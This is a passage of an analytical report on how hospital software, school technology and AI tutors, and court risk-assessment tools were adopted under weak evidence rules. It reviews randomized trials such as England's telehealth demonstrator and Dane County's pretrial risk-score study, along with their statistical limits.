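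It is welcome that the institution publicly checked its own prediction, but the reassessment doesn't show the effect of electronic records either, because spending might have grown by $900 billion without them. Its explanation also rests on the same assumption as the original forecast, that disappointing results reflect bad implementation. That may be correct, since the 2005 article already said that savings depended on connected systems and changes in care. But if disappointing results are always attributed to bad implementation, almost no result could count against the technology. Later research, which examines spending more directly, has not found that hospitals that met the meaningful use standard spend less per patient, though there is better evidence that electronic records make care safer.

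### What Congress took out of device review

The government was paying for this technology on a large scale, but Congress confirmed that most of it was outside FDA's authority. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed five categories of software, including electronic patient records, from the legal definition of a medical device. This changed little for records in practice because FDA had not been actively regulating them, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA’s Regulation of Software*.

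FDA tells developers that the exclusion covers software that stores, transfers or displays the equivalent of a paper chart. Software that interprets the records to diagnose or treat a patient needs a different exemption. According to *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?*, the health secretary can bring a function back under FDA's authority, but only after public notice and comment and a finding that it is reasonably likely to have "serious adverse health consequences". The burden of proof is therefore on the government, whereas a drug company must show that its product works before selling it.

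Decision support software has its own exemption, with four conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, says the software must not analyze medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, must work with medical information, must support a health professional rather than a patient, and must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation without relying primarily on the software. The last condition treats the clinician as the safeguard. It works if doctors check the reasoning, and less well if they are busy and have come to trust the software, a tendency known as automation bias.

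The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions on January 6, 2026. Its 2022 guidance had been stricter about software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now not enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

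Most medical devices reach the US market when the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which often takes no clinical trial, so the exemptions did not abolish a system of trials. The more certain loss is in reporting after a product goes on sale. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries connected with their products, but makers of exempt software have no such duty under the device rules.

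### What schools asked of a product

School buyers could have made vendors produce evidence by refusing to buy without it, but few have tried. In a survey of teachers and administrators in 17 US states, only 11 percent had requested peer-reviewed evidence before adopting a product, according to UNESCO's *Technology in education* (2023). In the United Kingdom, 7 percent of education technology companies had conducted randomized trials and 12 percent had used third-party certification.

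The 7 percent includes any company that has ever run a trial, even if the trial covered one product out of ten and found no benefit. A product can earn a certificate for good design or teachers' approval without anyone measuring learning. And a teacher choosing a free quiz app has less reason to ask for peer-reviewed evidence than a district signing a contract for 40,000 pupils. But the British and American figures are consistent with each other, because a vendor that pays for rigorous evidence will win few extra sales if nine buyers in ten do not ask for it.

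UNESCO also reports that education technology products change every 36 months on average. If a vendor began a one-year trial on the day it released a new version, the result would be useful for two years, as in the earlier example of the school district for which paying for a trial alone was not worthwhile. If recruiting schools and analyzing the results took another two years, the vendor would have replaced the product before the findings were ready. But a new version may change the interface and leave the underlying lessons the same, in which case an old trial would still be informative.

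When evidence exists, the seller has often paid for it. UNESCO gives the example of Pearson, an education company that funded its own studies to contest an independent analysis that found its products had no impact. Some buyers do not even track whether their software is used, although a login count would show this. Around two-thirds of education software licenses in the United States went unused.

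US federal law does define what counts as evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sets out four levels, usually called tiers:

| Tier | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-designed experiment with a statistically significant favorable effect |
| Moderate | The same from at least one quasi-experiment, which compares groups that chance did not create |
| Promising | The same from at least one correlational study that adjusts for differences between users and non-users |
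| Demonstrates a rationale | Research or a positive evaluation suggesting that the activity is likely to help, plus ongoing efforts to study its effects |

The lowest tier accepts products that nobody has tested. For example, a vendor can cite research showing that pupils learn more when they get quick feedback, explain that its software gives quick feedback, and start a study. The law sets no deadline for finishing the study, and the product keeps its status while the study goes on. A good argument for this tier is that a rule recognizing only tested products would leave schools no way to try new ones. But the tier leads to evidence only if someone later checks the results of the studies.

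The upper tiers have a subtler gap because they require only "at least one" favorable study. Under federal guidance, significant unfavorable findings can override a favorable study, but studies that find no effect do not count against a product. Suppose a vendor runs ten trials of software that has no effect. By the usual standard of significance, each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of a favorable result and the same chance of an unfavorable one. The vendor has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one favorable result and no unfavorable ones, which would let it advertise strong evidence.

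### What "validated" means in court

Legislators have been more demanding about risk assessment tools, at least on paper. Several states require or encourage courts to use a "validated" tool, a word that appears in Kentucky's pretrial law. California's Senate Bill 36 of 2019 defines validating a pretrial tool as measuring, by scientifically accepted methods, how accurately and reliably it assesses the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime, and whether it is biased by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies that use a tool had to validate it by July 2021 and must do so again at least every three years.

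Validation in this sense means predictive validity, or how well the scores predict what happens later. Suppose a county scores 1,000 people judges have released, and 30 percent of those with high scores later miss court, compared with 10 percent of those with low scores. The scores predicted missed court dates well, but they would have done so even if the judges had never looked at them. The result therefore cannot show whether the tool reduced missed court dates, reduced the number of people in jail, or changed any decision. The test also leaves out everyone the judges detained, since people in jail can't miss court.

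A county official, though, may take "validated" to mean that somebody has already tested the policy of using the tool. The requirement is still worth having because it exposes tools that predict no better than chance. California's version also makes agencies look for racial bias, which the school and hospital rules don't require.

Congress applied the same idea to federal prisons and added a deadline. The First Step Act, signed on December 21, 2018, gave the attorney general 210 days to develop and publish a system for assessing each prisoner's risk of reoffending. The Justice Department released it on July 19, 2019, the last day allowed. The Bureau of Prisons then had 180 days to assess every prisoner. Prisoners can earn credits from prison programs toward an earlier move to home confinement or supervised release, but they generally need a minimum or low risk score to use them.

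Researchers usually follow people for several years after release to see whether they reoffend. The developers had seven months, which was enough time to fit a formula to the records of past prisoners but not to find out whether using it would reduce crime. The act does require a yearly review, including statistical validation and a check for unwarranted disparities, and the department has since revised the tool. Under the act, an "evidence-based" prison program must either have been shown to reduce reoffending or be based on research indicating that it is likely to, a standard similar to the lowest school tier.

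The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, developed the Public Safety Assessment for pretrial decisions and gave it to courts free of charge, so price was no obstacle to adopting it. The tool is also cheap to run because it uses nine facts from a person's age and record and needs no interview. A free tool saves a poor county from paying a vendor for a secret formula. It also makes a trial look expensive by comparison, although the trial should be weighed against the tool's effect on thousands of people's liberty, not its price.

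### Which incentives the three fields share

In each field, buyers and rule-makers asked for something an official could verify quickly. Hospitals had to show that staff were ordering drugs by computer, schools could point to one favorable study or a plausible rationale, and courts needed a tool that predicted well. Each of these could be shown within a budget year or a legislative deadline. Changes in deaths, learning or crime take longer to appear, and attributing them to the technology requires a comparison group, which none of the rules required buyers to set up. The free-rider problem also applies here.

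The pressure to adopt came from different sources. Only hospitals stood to receive a large federal bonus for adopting software and, later, a penalty for refusing, so even those that doubted it had a strong financial reason to install it. Courts and prisons answered to legislators, some of whom had set deadlines. School products change fast enough to undermine a slow trial, while a formula with nine inputs can stay the same for years.

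The commercial motive to avoid a trial applies less widely than the other incentives. The Arnold Foundation, which had no sales to protect, helped pay for a randomized trial of its own tool. This is what one would expect if fear of losing customers is a large part of why vendors don't test their products, though a single case cannot prove it, and a foundation also risks its reputation in a trial.

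## Randomized trials of school technology

American schools can buy software without setting up a comparison group, but researchers have sometimes persuaded them to assign it to classrooms at random. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, which measure how spread out pupils' scores are. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The best one-on-one tutoring by skilled adults adds a third of a standard deviation or more, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). That moves the same pupil to about the 63rd percentile, but it often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year.

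### The study Congress ordered

In the No Child Left Behind Act, the main federal school law of the time, Congress told the Department of Education to study when classroom technology raises achievement. Researchers picked 16 commercial products for first-grade reading, fourth-grade reading, sixth-grade math, and algebra. They recruited 132 schools in 33 districts and, within each school, randomly chose which of the teachers who had volunteered would use the software. The trial included 439 teachers and more than 9,400 pupils. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) reported no significant gain in test scores in any of the four groups after one school year, 2004–05.

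The differences were small. On a scale where the national average is 50, first graders averaged 50.2 with the software and 49.5 without it, and sixth graders averaged 52.2 with it and 50.8 without it. Algebra students answered 37.3 percent of questions correctly with the software and 38.1 percent without it. Still, about nine in ten teachers said they would use the products again, according to Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues' follow-up report, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (2009).

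The follow-up added a second school year and reported separate results for ten products, which districts need when choosing among them. Only LeapTrack, a reading program for fourth graders, had a significant positive effect, raising scores by two points, or about 0.09 standard deviations. The other nine effects were split almost evenly between gains and losses. If none of the ten products had any effect, there would still have been a 22 percent chance that at least one would show a significant gain. But LeapTrack's result was well past the threshold for significance, and luck would produce a result that strong only about 5 percent of the time, so the gain is probably real.

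A statistically insignificant result does not prove that a product has no effect. For Destination Reading, a first-grade program, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The trial was better suited to judging the software products as a group than individually.

The study was also slow. The department planned it in 2003 and published the last results in 2009, by which time some developers had sold their product lines. The study cost $14.4 million, and the ten products it tested were already in wide use, according to *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores* (Viadero, 2009).

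### Would better implementation have helped?

Trade groups criticized the first results the day they came out. According to THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007), the Software & Information Industry Association argued that the researchers may not have accounted for how well schools used the products. On this view, the average obscures the results at schools that used them properly. The association had heard that pupils spent too little time on the software and that teachers got too little training, and it thought the first year was too early to judge.

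The critics' objection had some merit. Effects varied substantially between schools, and fourth graders gained more where their teachers reported heavier use. But the study had only about three teachers per school, so a school could look like a success because its best teacher happened to be assigned to the software group. Conditions were also better than many districts could expect. The teachers had volunteered and received 7.5 hours of training on average, and the researchers bought computers, memory and headphones where schools needed them. The critics pointed to eMINTS, a program with more than 200 hours of training, whose pupils scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than control classes. But eMINTS also supplied equipment and a curriculum, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when a district simply buys licenses.

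Campuzano and colleagues could partly test the objection in the second year, because 115 teachers stayed in the study and taught a new class. They compared the software's effect in each teacher's first and second years in the study, and took hours of use from the products' login records.

| Subject | Hours per pupil, first year | Hours per pupil, second year | Change in the software's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
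| First-grade reading | 43 | 20 | Not significant |
| Fourth-grade reading | 12 | 16 | Not significant |
| Sixth-grade math | 14 | 11 | Significantly worse |
| Algebra | 22 | 24 | Significantly better |

Algebra is the industry's best case because results improved once teachers knew the product, but in sixth-grade math results got worse. Campuzano and colleagues found no significant relationship between changes in hours of use and changes in effects. Only about a quarter of the original teachers were in this comparison, and nobody observed their lessons in the second year, so we can't tell from it what the algebra teachers did differently.

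Responding to people who thought the study had missed real gains, Mark Dynarski, who led it, told Viadero, "I'm not sure that the right answer isn't zero." In any case, the average is what matters to a district that buys for all its schools, as with RAND's forecast for hospitals.

### One Laptop per Child in Peru

The One Laptop per Child program supplied children with cheap, sturdy laptops in more than 40 countries. In Peru, an early randomized evaluation found no effect on achievement or enrollment after 15 months, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), an article by the researchers who ran the long-term follow-up.

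Fifteen months may be too short to see the effects of laptops, since teachers might need years to learn to teach with them and children's familiarity with computers might help them only in secondary school. The researchers therefore tracked 531 rural primary schools for ten years. A random draw had assigned 296 of them to the program and 235 to a control group. The program schools received almost one laptop per pupil in 2009, each with 39 applications and about 200 e-books.

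*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of laptops on test scores, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on university enrollment. This null result is more informative than most of those in the American software trial, because the schools' second-grade exam results rule out average gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in math and 0.03 in reading. There was also some evidence of harm. The share of pupils moving up to the next grade fell by one percentage point, though the statistical significance of this finding becomes borderline after a correction for testing several outcomes.

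The pupils got much better at using the laptops, by 0.4 standard deviations, but their scores on tests of cognitive skills did not improve. The most likely reason is that lessons barely changed. Most teachers in the program took a 40-hour course, but afterward they were no more skilled with computers than other teachers and used them in class only slightly more. Only about a fifth of pupils took their laptops home.

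The comparison weakened over time because some control schools received laptops from 2011 onward. By 2019 they had 0.4 per pupil, so the later results compare schools with more laptops to schools with fewer. The weaker comparison cannot explain the lack of gains in the first two years, when the control schools had none of the program's laptops.

### Practice software that raised scores

Software that sets exercises and responds to the answers has a better record than laptops alone. Oreopoulos and Low report that math practice software raises scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations in most experiments. One of the trials behind that range tested ASSISTments, a middle-school platform that gives pupils instant feedback on problems their teacher assigns. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that it produced strong results from fairly little practice. Gains were larger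 in a trial of Mindspark in India, where adaptive software replaced especially weak teaching.

In Taiwan, Chung and colleagues tested the effect of adapting exercises to each student, separately from the rest of the software. They gave 770 high school students the same AI tutor during a five-month programming course. The software chose each exercise for some students based on how they had been working, while the others followed a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam they took without help, according to a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues.

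Oreopoulos and Low ran their own trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. In each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in daily remedial sessions for pupils who were behind in math. The platform came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers. In the other grades, remedial sessions continued as usual, often with rival software. The program raised math scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year and cost roughly $15 per pupil. The best human tutoring raises scores about five times as much but costs more than a hundred times as much.

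Khanmigo probably contributed little to the gains. In the second year, 96 percent of pupils tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The gains also resemble earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. But those estimates do not come from a randomized trial, and no group in Tennessee used Khan Academy alone, so the tutor may have contributed something. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, three years before these results appeared.

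The Tennessee program had the advantage of protected time, because pupils practiced in a session they already had to attend. When use is optional, only about 5 percent of pupils use a product as its makers recommend, which researchers call the "five-percent problem". Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that helping teachers organize the practice raises both the time pupils spend on it and their scores, so the industry's argument in 2007 had some merit. Results also depend on the comparison, since software looks better against a weak lesson than against a good teacher or a competing product.

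### Fifty-two studies of AI

Schools have adopted chatbots faster than researchers have tested them in trials. Miami-Dade in Florida has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, while New York City and Los Angeles have moved to restrict such tools, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers on AI relevant to schools. None of the 20 measured the effect of students' own use of AI in American schools. The count had reached 52 when Stanford's AI Hub for Education published an update on November 10.

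Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, but only two of those used random assignment, one with 58 participants and the other with 6,997 in 20 schools. Most of the new research on students comes from universities, and much of it concerns science and computing rather than reading or math. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence still does not show whether any gains last.

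The larger American trial shows how a modest result can be reported as good news. Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly gave middle schoolers practice software with or without an AI tutor, and required half of each group to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. FutureEd reported, under the headline *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, that pupils learned slightly more with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule. Walker and colleagues describe the same trial less favorably. They report that the tutor slowed pupils down and did not improve their overall learning on a later test, though with the rule it helped on one item they had practiced.

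Combining many studies does not help if the studies, or the methods for combining them, are poor. Barshay (2026) reported in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all positive, found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Performance with the tool and learning without it

Students often produce better work while they have a chatbot, then do no better, or worse, once it is gone. Bastani and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye over four 90-minute math sessions. Students given a standard GPT-4 chatbot got better marks on practice problems, but their scores fell by 17 percent on an exam they took without it. A school that looked only at the practice marks would have judged this chatbot a success. Another version, which used guidance from teachers and withheld answers, largely avoided the drop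 in exam scores.

The loss can also appear weeks later. Barcaui randomly assigned 85 Brazilian business students to prepare a presentation with ChatGPT or with conventional resources. The ChatGPT group needed 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. (They had studied for barely half as long, which may explain part of the difference.)

Everyday use shows signs of the same problem. Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a math platform, before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. On supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. The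 study is a natural experiment, and nobody observed the students cheating, but the pattern is hard to explain if they were still doing the practice themselves.

But AI does not always impede learning. Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic with either AI or traditional resources, and the AI group knew more both immediately afterward and a week later. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 college students, students learned more from a chatbot that gave the answer and an explanation at once than from one that began with encouragement and hints, which is nearly the opposite of what the Turkish trial would suggest.

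Walker and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether students use AI to understand the material or to do the work for them. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is exploratory, because students in these trials mostly chose how to use the tool, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

The most encouraging school trial comes from Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their math lessons. They set the objectives and led class discussions, and pupils worked in pairs. Among 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8, the program raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than three times the yearly gain in Tennessee. Pupils who were already stronger in math gained more. Google, which makes Gemini, was one of the organizations behind the trial, so an independent replication would be valuable. The lessons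 also changed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI.

### AI for lesson planning

Trials of AI for teachers have shown clearer benefits, at least for the teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, commissioned a randomized trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools in autumn 2025. Over ten weeks, teachers in the Aila group averaged two and a half hours of preparation a week, 49 minutes less than the comparison group. The comparison teachers could use other AI tools, so Aila may save more time when compared with using no AI.

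An earlier English trial of ChatGPT involved 259 science teachers in 68 schools. They saved about 31 percent of their preparation time, or 25 minutes a week, with no detected loss in lesson plan quality. But use declined during both trials, and fewer than one in five teachers in the Aila trial felt the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning.

Pupils may not learn as much when technology reduces their teachers' preparation, and a trial in Türkiye suggests a reason for concern. In the trial, which covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students, Sungu and colleagues gave some teachers a general teaching chatbot for one semester and left the others to work as usual. Average exam scores did not change, but students whose teachers had the chatbot became less motivated and less confident. Scores fell among students of teachers who had performed worse before the experiment, according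 to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate materials and accepted them with little revision.

Nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI, but this did not protect their motivation, despite the advice in the headline of Meltzer's *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (2026). The chatbot was much broader than Aila, so the Turkish result may not apply in England. Still, it is a good reason for the next trial of a planning tool to test pupils as well as measure how long teachers spend planning.

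### Two tutors with opposite results

In November 2026 Barshay reported two studies of AI tutors, both led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. One tutor appeared to help and the other to do harm, but both results are less clear than they look.

The apparent success was Goblins, a math practice website that a school district in Deer Valley, Arizona, rolled out to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025–26. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in math than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equates this to three extra months of learning. The study was not randomized, and its comparison of heavy users with light users is close to the method that Campbell recommended in jest. The apparent gain is also suspiciously large for so little practice. It exceeds the effect of being assigned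 to Khan Academy in Tennessee, where pupils did about 30 extra minutes of practice a week. Some of the difference probably arises because more motivated pupils used Goblins more. Usage was more encouraging, since half the pupils reached two problems a week, although only 6 percent used the site for half an hour a week.

The apparent failure was an assistant that the University of Maryland built on GPT-4o to answer questions from course materials. To test it before offering it to all 40,000 students, researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in fall 2025. Comparing sections of the same course, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online course activities by 0.90. Across all 2,379 students, the drop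 in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

But Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only about 15 percent of students with access used the assistant. If it affected only its users, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to believe because it would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant changed their courses, for example by setting fewer online activities, or perhaps that group happened to have tougher graders, which can easily occur with 30 instructors. The trial is a good reason not to expect a large benefit from simply switching such a tool on, and the university is holding off. It is much weaker evidence that the assistant itself made students learn less.

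Accelerate had independent researchers evaluate several AI products, including Goblins, during 2025–26. Together the evaluations followed about 21,000 students in 14 states and compared those who used a tool with similar students who did not. Accelerate chose products that schools were already using, and the vendors and districts agreed to the evaluations before seeing any data. Accelerate has promised to publish a summary of every study, including those with disappointing results.

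LitLab listens to young children read aloud and scores their accuracy and speed. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) reports that pupils in nine Arkansas elementary schools whose teachers used LitLab gained two to three months of reading growth beyond typical levels. Accelerate calls this promising but says that such a large effect over a fairly short period needs further study. This study was not randomized either, so the teachers who used LitLab may have differed from those who did not. Accelerate hopes to settle the question for Goblins with a randomized trial.

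## Randomized trials in hospitals and courts

Trials in hospitals and courts can measure outcomes that matter in themselves, such as deaths and arrests. But the technology often affects these outcomes only if several people respond in turn. A home glucose meter keeps a patient out of hospital only if a nurse responds to the readings and the patient follows the advice. A risk score prevents a crime only if the judge changes the decision because of it and the defendant then behaves differently. Each step can fail, so the effects tend to be small, and only a very large trial can detect them.

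### England's telehealth trial

In 2006 England's Department of Health announced three large pilots of telehealth, called the Whole System Demonstrator, in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. Patients with diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition) received equipment such as a glucose meter, weighing scales or a device that measures blood oxygen. They took readings at home up to five days a week, and nurses at a monitoring center watched for signs of trouble. Advocates expected this to prevent emergencies and save money. In *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality*, Steventon and Bardsley (2012) call the evaluation the largest trial of telehealth in the world.

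Local professionals advised that people would probably not accept random assignment of individual patients. The researchers therefore randomized general practices, the clinics where people in England register with a family doctor. Patients at some practices received telehealth, while patients at the others received usual care and were offered telehealth a year later. A total of 3,230 patients from 179 practices joined between May 2008 and November 2009.

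Randomizing practices had two drawbacks. Patients at the same practice tend to resemble each other, so each extra patient adds less information. The planners had allowed for only a tiny resemblance, but the actual figure was 17 times as large. By the standard formula, the 3,154 patients in the analysis provided about as much information as 2,450 unrelated patients. Recruiters who visited patients also often knew whether the practice was in the telehealth group, which could have influenced whom they signed up.

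Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2012) published the main results in *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality*:

| Over 12 months | Telehealth | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted to hospital | 42.9% | 48.2% |
| Emergency admissions per patient | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Days in hospital per patient | 4.87 | 5.68 |
| Patients who died | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Hospital care cost £188 less per telehealth patient, but the difference was not statistically significant and excluded the cost of telehealth itself. In *Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions* (2013), Henderson, Knapp and colleagues estimated that cost at £1,847 per patient a year. They measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poorer health as a fraction. Telehealth patients gained an extra 0.012 QALYs, or about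 four days of full health, at a cost of £92,000 per QALY. NICE, the health service's adviser, usually accepts a maximum of £20,000 to £30,000. At £30,000, telehealth had an 11 percent chance of being good value.

Henderson and colleagues tested two possible industry objections, that equipment gets cheaper and that the monitoring centers were working well below capacity. Neither change was enough by itself, but with equipment 80 percent cheaper and the centers full, the cost fell to £12,000 per QALY and the chance of good value rose to 61 percent.

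A more serious objection is that the calculation left out deaths, because it covered only patients who answered questionnaires a year later. If telehealth prevented 3.7 deaths per 100 patients, each death avoided cost about £50,000 in equipment and monitoring, which many health systems would consider good value. The case for telehealth therefore depends heavily on whether the fall in deaths was real.

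### Why the researchers doubted the fall in deaths

The Department of Health publicized a 45 percent reduction in mortality. A comment in the BMJ, which published the trial, described the absolute fall of 3.7 percentage points as less compelling. The comment still called the result good news because it meant 59 fewer deaths, but agreed with an accompanying editorial that the result needed a plausible explanation. Chance is a poor explanation, since it would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. But the effect was larger than earlier research had found even for heart failure, the condition with the best evidence. The Nuffield Trust, the research institute that led the analysis, also noted that another study had found more deaths among telehealth patients.

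The gap in hospital admissions between the groups opened mainly because emergency admissions in the usual-care group jumped from 0.13 to 0.18 per patient in the first three months. Without those months, the difference in the share of patients admitted would not have been significant. Recruiters may have sent usual-care patients to hospital after finding untreated problems. Or those patients may have become anxious about their health, perhaps because they knew they were missing out on telehealth. In either case, part of the apparent benefit came from the trial raising admissions in the comparison group.

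Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015) checked the usual-care group against people outside the trial in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*. They searched the records of 88,830 eligible patients in the same areas who had not taken part, and matched each trial patient to one with a similar history, using 65 facts such as age, prescriptions and past admissions. If the usual-care group had really received usual care, it should have fared about as well as its matches. But 5.7 percent of the group died, compared with 2.9 percent of the matches. Telehealth patients died at nearly the same rate as their own matches, 2.8 percent against 2.1 percent. (These rates are lower than the original ones partly because the check left out some participants.)

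The check supports two interpretations. People who joined the trial may have been sicker than their records showed. If that was equally true of both groups, telehealth did save lives, by lowering the death rate among sick volunteers to the ordinary rate. But if recruiters happened to sign up frailer patients at the usual-care practices, telehealth may have done nothing. The two groups had similar recorded health at the start, which makes the second interpretation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers found it hard to see how the trial itself could have caused so many extra deaths, and thought unrecorded differences in health were a more likely explanation.

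A parallel trial gave less reason for optimism about remote monitoring in general. It recruited 2,600 people with social care needs to compare telecare, a system of automatic monitoring, with usual care. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reports that 46.8 percent of the telecare group and 49.2 percent of the usual-care group went into hospital within a year, a difference that was not statistically significant.

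Mersey Care, an English health service provider, has run telehealth for the same three conditions for more than a decade. Researchers have only now set out a plan to measure its effects, in *Telehealth to reduce compound pressures on the National Health Service*. They will compare users with non-users rather than assign patients at random.

### The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment turns nine facts about an arrested person into three scores. The facts are the person's age and eight details of the current charge and criminal history. Race and gender are not used. Two of the scores rate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of an arrest for a violent crime. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each county uses its own table, the Decision Making Framework, to turn the scores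 into a recommendation about bail and supervision. Two counties can therefore make different recommendations for people with the same scores.

By early 2020 dozens of places, including three entire states, used the tool, according to an interim report on its first randomized trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). Researchers had validated the tool's predictions in several places, but no earlier trial had tested whether showing judges the scores did any good.

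Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the state capital, Madison, agreed to test the tool. The county was worried about racial disparities in its courts. Work on the tool began there in December 2016, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). At a defendant's first hearing in the county, an official called a commissioner either releases the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return, or sets cash bail.

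The method of randomizing was simple and cheap. A clerk gave each case the next number in sequence. If the number was even, staff handed the commissioner a printout with the scores and recommendation, and if it was odd, they did not. This continued from mid-2017 until the end of 2019, and the researchers then followed each person for up to two years. (The county began printing scores for every eligible defendant in January 2020, four years before the final results.)

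Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported those results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners did respond to the printout. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 percent received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The interim report also found that bail varied less from case to case when commissioners had the printout, which some people would count as a gain in fairness.

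But the changes in bail led to no detectable benefit or harm. Some 28 percent of people in the printout group and 27 percent in the other group faced a new arrest or citation before their case ended, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial also found no significant effect on missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

### Two explanations for the null result

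Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. This comparison shares a weakness with most validation studies. It includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and commissioners may have kept the riskiest people in, so the tool may predict somewhat better than it appears to.

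The other explanation is that bail had little effect on behavior. Using recent statistical methods, the researchers estimated that the bail decision would change whether a person committed a crime or missed court for only about 5 percent of those arrested. If so, even perfect predictions would have done little to help commissioners improve these outcomes.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the result on days in jail. Bail can keep people in jail whether or not it deters them, so a tool that changed bail might have changed time in jail too. Perhaps most people could pay $500 quickly, or stricter decisions for some people offset more lenient decisions for others.

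### How many defendants a trial needs

Suppose a risk score changes the bail decision for 10 percent of people, and 5 percent of people respond to bail terms. If those 10 percent are no more responsive than anyone else, then 10 percent of 5 percent, or 5 people in 1,000, will behave differently. Because some of the changed decisions will make behavior worse, the arrest rate would fall by at most half a percentage point, from 27 percent to 26.5 percent.

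A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a change:

number per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the usual rate of arrest and d is the change in that rate. If p is 0.27 and d is 0.005, a trial needs about 126,000 people per group. The Dane County trial had 2,262 arrests in its first 12 months, so at that rate it would have needed more than a century to reach that size.

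At that rate, 30 months would produce about 2,800 cases per group, enough to detect a change of a little over three percentage points. A null result was therefore likely from the start, whether the tool was slightly useful or useless. The trial is still informative for county officials who expect a risk score to transform public safety, because an effect that large would probably have shown up. It provides much weaker evidence on whether the tool prevents a few crimes a year, which might be enough to justify using a tool that is free and cheap to run.

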